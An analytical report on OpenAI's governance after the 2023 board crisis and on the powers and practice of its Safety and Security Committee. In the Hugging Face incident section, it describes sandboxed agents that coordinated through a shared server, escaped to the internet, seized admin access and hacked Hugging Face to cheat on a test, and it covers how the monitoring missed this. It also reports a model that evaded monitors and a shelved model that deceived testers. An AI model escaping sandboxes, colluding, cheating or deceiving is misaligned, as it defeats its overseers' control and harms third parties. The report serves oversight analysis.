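Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

At one meeting, Murati and other OpenAI executives also threatened to quit unless the directors explained Altman's dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was defensible, since OpenAI was a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose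 jobs and shares were at stake.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Overnight Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. By Monday 20 November most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Nearly all of the roughly 800 employees eventually signed, according to Good Morning America. Murati and Sutskever were among them. TechCrunch noted that the dismissal coincided with a tender offer in which employees could sell some of their shares, and many employees therefore stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

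The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined, with Taylor as chairman. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at that point. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff, Altman said that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer (Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

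### Altman's response and the WilmerHale review

Altman has said little in public about the individual allegations. When The Verge asked why the board had lost trust in him, he said the directors could answer that better, and in May 2024 he said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. In March 2024 he had apologised for how he handled a dispute with a director he believed was harming the company. The dispute was probably over a paper Toner published in October 2023, which implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy. McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever, however, thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and at one point he too supported removing Toner.

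The new board responded to the allegations mainly through an outside review, for which Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not prompted the decision. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond.

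This is compatible with most of Toner's account. The directors could have dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, even if they thought safety reviews were among the subjects he had misled them about. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement accurately described the directors' reasons, but the summary did not settle whether Altman had misled them.

OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Zilis testified that the firm had not shared what really happened with the public. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat.

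### Could the board have made the dismissal stick?

Directors cannot monitor a chief executive if they depend on that person for facts. McCauley told the court that overseeing the for-profit company was the board's job, but that the directors did not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. The law protects directors who rely on officers' reports, but that protection is little help to directors who no longer believe the officer. OpenAI's directors eventually got information from other executives, but by then they were deciding whether to dismiss Altman. Had they received it earlier, they might have used it to correct how OpenAI reviewed its models.

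The second problem was that the board could not use its strongest power, dismissing Altman, without risking the company. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to do so. But the staff could leave together, and Microsoft had offered Altman a place to rebuild. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few people to run it. Zilis said the episode changed her view of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. She recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". A regulator's order is less exposed to this kind of pressure. For example, Boeing's engineers could not have ended the grounding of the 737 MAX by threatening to leave for Airbus.

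Others blame the directors' conduct more than the limits of their power. Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement. The directors could also have tried less drastic measures first. Since they had the authority to dismiss Altman, they could presumably have ordered Kwon or the Deployment Safety Board to report to them directly, or required their approval for major releases.

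A slower process would have had its own risks. If Sutskever was right about Altman, a full inquiry would have given Altman time to win over directors and staff. A detailed explanation might have exposed Murati and Sutskever as the board's sources.

A better explanation from the board might not have been enough. The best evidence is that Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although they knew the case against him as well as anyone. Murati feared that the company would "completely" blow up. The directors' mistakes mattered, since better preparation might have won over some employees and given Microsoft less reason to intervene. But employees had a share sale approaching and jobs on offer elsewhere, so even a careful board could have lost.

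OpenAI mostly treated the episode as a problem of governance procedures. In March 2024 it announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, additional board committees and an anonymous hotline that gave employees and contractors an official way to raise concerns. It formed a safety committee two months later. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that May that OpenAI was in no position to regulate itself and that governments should step in. McCauley similarly said at the trial that it was "very suboptimal" to leave such decisions to one chief executive when the public good was at stake.

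## The legal powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations. By October 2025 it could halt the release of a model, and OpenAI had confirmed that power in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The agreements are fairly precise about what the committee may do, but much vaguer about how it learns of problems and whom it has to tell.

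### From advice to a power over releases

The board created the committee six months after it rehired Altman. Four directors led it: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI (2024), five senior staff also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board. Altman and his staff were therefore assessing their own work, and Fortune (2024) wrote that his role might attract scrutiny.

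Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined the committee in June 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. In September the board adopted the committee's recommendation to become independent of management. Kolter became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Altman, Taylor and the staff members left.

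The committee also gained its first power over releases, announced in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). It would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay one until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. This wording left unclear whether the committee's four members could delay a launch that the other directors supported.

The agreements of October 2025 came out of a dispute about OpenAI's structure. Since 2019 the nonprofit had controlled a for-profit subsidiary whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would fund work in fields such as health care and education. Charity law commits a nonprofit's assets to its mission, so the attorneys general could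 have gone to court to stop the restructuring.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In a letter its lawyers sent to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said its board had decided on the change after talking to both offices and to civic leaders.

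Bonta's office and the nonprofit then agreed on the California memorandum, dated 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection with nearly identical conditions the next day. OpenAI Group, the new PBC, took over the business.

### What the committee can stop

The committee's strongest power comes from paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lets it require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Unlike the 2024 announcement, the paragraph gives this power to the committee without mentioning the full board.

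Paragraph 11 says the committee can halt the release of a model, but doesn't mention halting training or internal use, or withdrawing a model that is already public. The committee may be able to require these steps as "mitigation measures", since its remit covers both development and deployment, but OpenAI could dispute that.

The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but does not need his consent. No clause requires notice if the Foundation's board replaces the committee's members, and none addresses whether the full board can overrule them.

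Paragraph 9 adds an approval right that depends on a contract. A board committee normally exercises the powers of the board that created it. The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, but OpenAI Group has its own board, so the two organisations agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with their practice before the restructuring.

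Outsiders don't know what that practice was, so they can't tell whether managers must wait for the committee's agreement before each major release or whether the committee only has a chance to object. The second arrangement would make the right closer to a veto.

### The mission as the only permitted consideration

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance several interests, but paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's charter to forbid this on safety and security issues. On those issues, directors may consider only the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

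This rule preserves part of the nonprofit's position before the restructuring, when the mission took priority over profit in everything the for-profit did. Now the mission has that priority only on safety and security, and directors can weigh shareholders' interests when they decide on other matters, such as pricing or lobbying. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original plan, called the rule a "critical foundational requirement" but expressed regret that it did not explicitly cover lobbying.

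The mission also gives directors wide discretion. A director who believed that a new model would speed up medical research could vote to release it despite serious risks, while considering only humanity's benefit. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. This doesn't affect the memorandum, because paragraph 3 ties it to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form can't change. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles that includes long-term safety, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that the principles would legally bind the company only if they were in its certificate of incorporation.

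The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI Group. When the restructuring closed, it held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed and might bias the committee's decisions. The money would go to the Foundation's charitable work, so the incentive is weaker than a personal bonus, but a director could easily come to see a higher share price as good for the mission.

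### What the committee learns and whom it tells

Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the material regularly sent to the company's directors, plus anything else they are sent about safety and security. The other original members sit on the company's board, so they see the same material.

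This would not have solved the problem of 2022 and 2023, when management did not give the directors reliable information. If managers keep a failed test from the company's board, paragraph 10 does not entitle Kolter to see it. The memorandum also does not create a position like that of a bank's chief risk officer, who must report directly to the risk committee.

Paragraph 13 may be more useful, because it requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation access, free of charge, to the research, models and employees it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for full-time staff to examine test results. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence as of September 2026 that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

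No clause obliges the committee to report its decisions to the state or the public. The reporting duties in the memorandum concern other things:

- Under paragraph 17, OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It need not mention the committee.
- Under paragraph 18, the attorney general's office can meet members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. The SSC's members are under no obligation to attend.
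- Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move out of California.
- Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but to review those transactions, not the safety of a model.

Bonta can still ask about the committee at the quarterly meetings, because OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. But he would have to know what to ask, since the memorandum would not require anyone to tell him if the committee approved a release over the objections of OpenAI's safety staff. Not For Private Gain had urged both attorneys general to demand written records, made at the time, of the committee's reasoning for each important decision.

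OpenAI has not released the documents that define the committee's powers. The memorandum refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee, but quotes only one phrase from it. OpenAI has also not published the agreement on staff and resources or the approval contract, although it must send the attorney general a copy of the contract and any material amendments.

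OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security", and this may be the most important omission. The phrase determines when the committee's approval right applies and when the company's directors must ignore profit. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If OpenAI classes such a contract as an ordinary business decision, the committee may have no say in it, and directors can consider the revenue.

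### Who can enforce the promises

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California memorandum. Paragraph 24 sends disputes between them to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Under paragraph 27, neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent, which makes it much harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without consulting the public.

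| Promise | Who could go to court |
|---|---|
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security (paragraph 8) | The company's shareholders, including the Foundation; the attorney general, against the Foundation, if the charter lacked the rule |
| The committee has an approval right (9) | The Foundation, against the company; the attorney general, against the Foundation, if it never signed the contract |
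| The chair can attend company meetings, and the committee can halt releases (10 and 11) | The attorney general, against the Foundation |
| The company supplies staff and resources (13) | The Foundation, against the company |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board (14) | The attorney general, against the Foundation |
| Annual reports, meetings, notice and experts' costs (17 to 20) | The attorney general, against the Foundation |

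The company's shareholders are unlikely to enforce the mission rule, because any shareholder other than the Foundation who sued would be asking a judge to put that shareholder's financial interests last. The Foundation has better reasons to sue, but nearly all its directors also run the company.

The remaining enforcers are the attorneys general, who can sue for breach of the agreements and can also act under charity law if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. Not For Private Gain argued that they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To do so, they would need evidence of the committee's motives, which it does not have to disclose, and they would probably have to overcome the business judgment rule.

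The memorandum sets no fines. A judge could order OpenAI to keep a promise, but the state would first have to learn of the breach and prepare a case, perhaps within the few days before a launch.

The memorandum gives no rights to people harmed by a model or to OpenAI's employees. Jennings's office says she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Beneficiaries themselves generally can't sue a charity for neglecting its mission.

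Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's shift towards profit was a private attempt at enforcement. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial, and OpenAI completed it that October. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to reach its verdict in May 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

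The verdict left open whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission, and it shows how easily a private case can fail before a court reaches that question, even when the plaintiff is a co-founder who can afford years of litigation. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) reports that legal scholars could not find any case that enforced a PBC's public purpose. The first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties, in July 2026, favoured the directors.

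### Directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this is "to avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, since a Foundation whose directors never attended company meetings could end up as poorly informed as the board of 2023. But the Foundation's main power over the company is to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the Foundation's directors would mostly be using that power on themselves.

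Paragraph 14 required that, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. The wording suggests that an existing director would leave the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards. Instead, the Foundation appointed a new director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, accepted that this met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. It also noted that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only on its board.

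Several of the other nine have business ties to OpenAI or its market, which Not For Private Gain listed in 2026:

- Altman has invested in companies that supply or work with OpenAI, including the energy company Helion.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
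- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also OpenAI customers.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests rule out independence. If these six ties counted, most of the directors who serve on both boards would not qualify as independent.

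The committee looks better than the full board. D'Angelo is its only member on the list, and neither Kolter nor Christiano owes any duty to the company's shareholders. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on the company's board, but paragraph 8 forbids them to consider shareholders' interests there when the issue is safety or security. Their conflict is most serious when someone has to decide whether an issue counts as safety or security. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance chief helps to provide.

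Other shareholders also have some influence over these directors. A two-thirds vote can remove a company director, though shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on shareholdings in October 2025 and assuming one vote per share, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required the support of holders of about 90% of the remaining shares. The other shareholders cannot remove anyone from the Foundation's board or from the committee.

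### Is the nonprofit's control illusory?

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the for-profit follow its values. Public Citizen had argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the combined organisation had operated as a for-profit since at least November 2023, when the board failed to remove Altman. Other critics focused on the overlapping boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

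The attorneys general described the result very differently. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". According to Claims Journal (2026), Bonta said the concessions would make OpenAI use its charitable assets "for their intended purpose". Both promised to keep monitoring OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

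The attorneys general secured a great deal more than OpenAI had proposed in December 2024. That plan would have given the nonprofit no say over releases and removed most of the states' authority over the business. Not For Private Gain, which still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the proposal. But the nonprofit ended up weaker than it was before the restructuring, because it gave up day-to-day control of the business and the mission now takes priority over profit only on safety and security issues.

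Weissman's objection is about conduct, so no legal text can answer it. His claim that there was no evidence became harder to defend in May 2026, when Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to releases. But his doubt that the directors are willing to confront the company remains reasonable while nine of the 11 help to run it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, and that its value would depend on who the members were, how active they were and how close to OpenAI.

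## How OpenAI's committee has worked in practice

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee uses its powers is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave on 12 May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes part of the transcript, in which Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, and that waiting for the data also delayed the model. He also testified that nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

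The California memorandum leaves open whether the committee has an approval right or something closer to a veto, and Kolter's answer helps settle this. If a request for data held up a release, managers were waiting for the committee to finish, as an approval right would require, at least for the models Kolter had in mind. But he spoke of requesting delays, not ordering them, so he gave no example of the committee overruling anyone.

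Kolter was under oath and has no seat on the company's board, so there is little reason to doubt that the delays happened. But he was describing his own committee's work, and evidence that the nonprofit still had control helped OpenAI in the case. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why. The absence of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for short delays that had little effect on the company.

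### The Hugging Face incident

On the day Kolter testified, an OpenAI model in training left a note on an internal server, asking other models for a file it could not find. Ten weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little human direction. OpenAI had put them in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared server that supplied software packages. Many were taking a test of hacking ability, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack.

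The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August. The entries about the committee come from a statement that OpenAI (2026) first posted on 21 July and later updated.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began using the shared server as a message board | No known response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
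| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which crashed | Responders opened a security incident, found the administrator access and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | No known break-out | Staff brought a rebuilt server online, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed the hacking tests |
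| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A further monitoring alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
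| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and realised that its own models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public, and said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls |
| 28 July | | OpenAI said it would take its review to the committee once the review was complete |

OpenAI's last step towards understanding what had happened was partly luck. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack, according to notes from OpenAI's August talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

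The critics' dates mostly match OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain wrote that agents had used the message board since 12 May, that responders let the test continue on 27 June, and that tests resumed on 7 July. All three dates appear in the technical report. The group also wrote that a week passed before OpenAI realised what its models had done, which is right if the week is counted from the end of the intrusion on 13 July. OpenAI's own documents differ on the date of the server rebuild. The technical report has the rebuilt server online on 6 July, but the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July.

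Outside investigators checked only part of this history. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the team's observation in late May and the week in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. The investigators aimed to understand how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI's managers responded. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of who knew what inside the company.

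That account is fairly credible because it is unflattering. Unlike the unrecorded repair at Boeing, the problem was visible inside the company, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the break-in. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI wrote that a week later its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. They treated the crash as a security flaw to patch, not as a sign that agents were cooperating to get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warning signs, and OpenAI conceded that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

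In the responders' defence, odd network activity may not have looked alarming during a hacking test, and the agents were using previously unknown flaws in the server software. OpenAI also had a better detector that it hadn't switched on for these tests. It reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out while it works) and flags misconduct. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

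The committee first appears in the public record of the incident on 21 July, one day after OpenAI connected its models to the attack. OpenAI's statement that day described the committee as "regularly" briefed, but the briefings can't have gone on for long unless they had started earlier for another reason. OpenAI said they concerned its new controls and their effects, and did not say whether they also covered the causes of the incident. The technical report ends by stating that the investigation and repairs went through OpenAI's "established safety governance processes", and names the committee as one of them. It does not give a date for the committee's involvement or any conclusion the committee reached.

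OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the events of May, June or early July. Management probably did not, because the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand those events. Directors could have learned of the problem only from someone more junior, such as a member of the team that noticed it in May.

Even a well-informed committee would have had trouble using its clearest power, halting a release. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would not have had a pre-release review. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the agents in the test ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. The committee would have had to rely on its power to require other "mitigation measures", which may not cover internal tests.

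The restart on 7 July was the best opportunity for a check of this kind. Like a release, it was a single decision that staff could have delayed. They made it two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, and the agents were back on the internet the day after the restart. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. None of the changes to incident response listed in OpenAI's technical report requires staff to tell the committee.

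### Who held back Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra?

In the two months after the incident, OpenAI made several decisions to slow down. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees management's decisions. OpenAI last updated the framework before the memorandum confirmed the committee's power to halt releases.

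The first of these decisions was to slow training after the incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence about Astra, the model the company was preparing to release. On 7 August OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, and that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

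OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, which means that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release and disclosed that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

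OpenAI published some good evidence for releasing Astra. The company built a new test from the hardest tasks in the hacking exam and added tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

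But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to include incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI was releasing a better-behaved model whose misbehaviour would be harder to detect, six weeks after an incident that the company believed monitoring would have caught. The committee exists to judge such trade-offs independently, but the public doesn't know what it concluded.

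OpenAI's announcements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the committee. They use "we" for every decision, and the framework gives the decision to management. If Kolter's description of a final review still applied, the committee presumably reviewed Astra before the release. It may have asked for some of the delay, but there is no public evidence that it did.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI probably gave up a lot by cancelling it. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help,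 according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

Here too, the explanation came from a manager, and the committee's part in the decision is unknown. Managers may have shelved the model because they expected the committee to reject it, in which case the committee was effective without visibly acting. They also had their own reasons to shelve it. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident caused by models exceeding their instructions, and a model that deceives its testers may be both dangerous and a bad product.

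### Part-time directors and 200 safety staff

All of the committee's members serve part-time. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found that those employees worked on grants and general operations, and that the Foundation still had no chief executive in September.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation did not have staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research, though. For oversight, the Foundation needs a few people who can read the company's test results sceptically and tell the committee what is missing, rather than laboratories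 of its own.

About 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety at the time of the trial, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) report on Kolter's testimony. Kolter listed a team for safeguards and evaluations, one for the Preparedness Framework, one for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), one for the written rules on model behaviour, and others for investigations. The committee can learn a great deal from these teams, but they work for the managers whose decisions it reviews.

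Management can also reorganise these teams. OpenAI has dissolved two that worked on longer-term dangers: the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and the AGI readiness team. Critics saw the closures as a retreat from safety. Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research, but this does not establish how much of the work ended. The committee may also now have to ask several managers about a subject it used to hear about from one team with its own leader. A few days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving too. Jain held the post by late September.

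The committee may have help that isn't publicly documented, such as staff lent by the company. If it has no help, the Foundation is partly responsible, because the Foundation could demand staff under the memorandum.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the committee when the Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026. Until then, Kolter had been the committee's only specialist in AI research. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now-standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is a senior technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models.

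In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano explained his decision by pointing to the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He subjectively estimated this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research themselves, which could make them improve very quickly, and that current training methods may push agents to undermine human control in pursuit of rewards. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

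He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot currently verify most of the committee's work.

According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself as a government adviser from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement lists no subjects from which he must recuse himself as a member of the committee. The arrangement protects OpenAI's competitors from having one of its directors test their models, but it also removes an expert from the government's evaluations.

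Christiano attends meetings of the company's board as an observer without a vote. Because an observer is not a director, this is compatible with OpenAI's promise to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. It also gives him information about the company that a director who attended only the Foundation's meetings would lack. The promise makes a limited contribution to the committee's independence, since three of the committee's five members still sit on both boards.

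### Three dismissed employees write to the committee

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. About a week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three appealed to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals and the rumours about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

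The dispute is partly about contact with outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Both said they had acted within OpenAI's policies or norms at the time. In Korbak's case, according to the letter, the company was still developing its policies during the investigation. All three denied leaking information for a news article about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

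Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says she had asked for this access to be removed, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also wrote that rumours linked them to a memo for the board, and that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

The letter gives only the employees' side. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and since the letter describes the policies as unsettled, the two sides may have honestly disagreed about where the limits were. Judging who was right would require seeing the messages and documents involved, which the committee could ask for.

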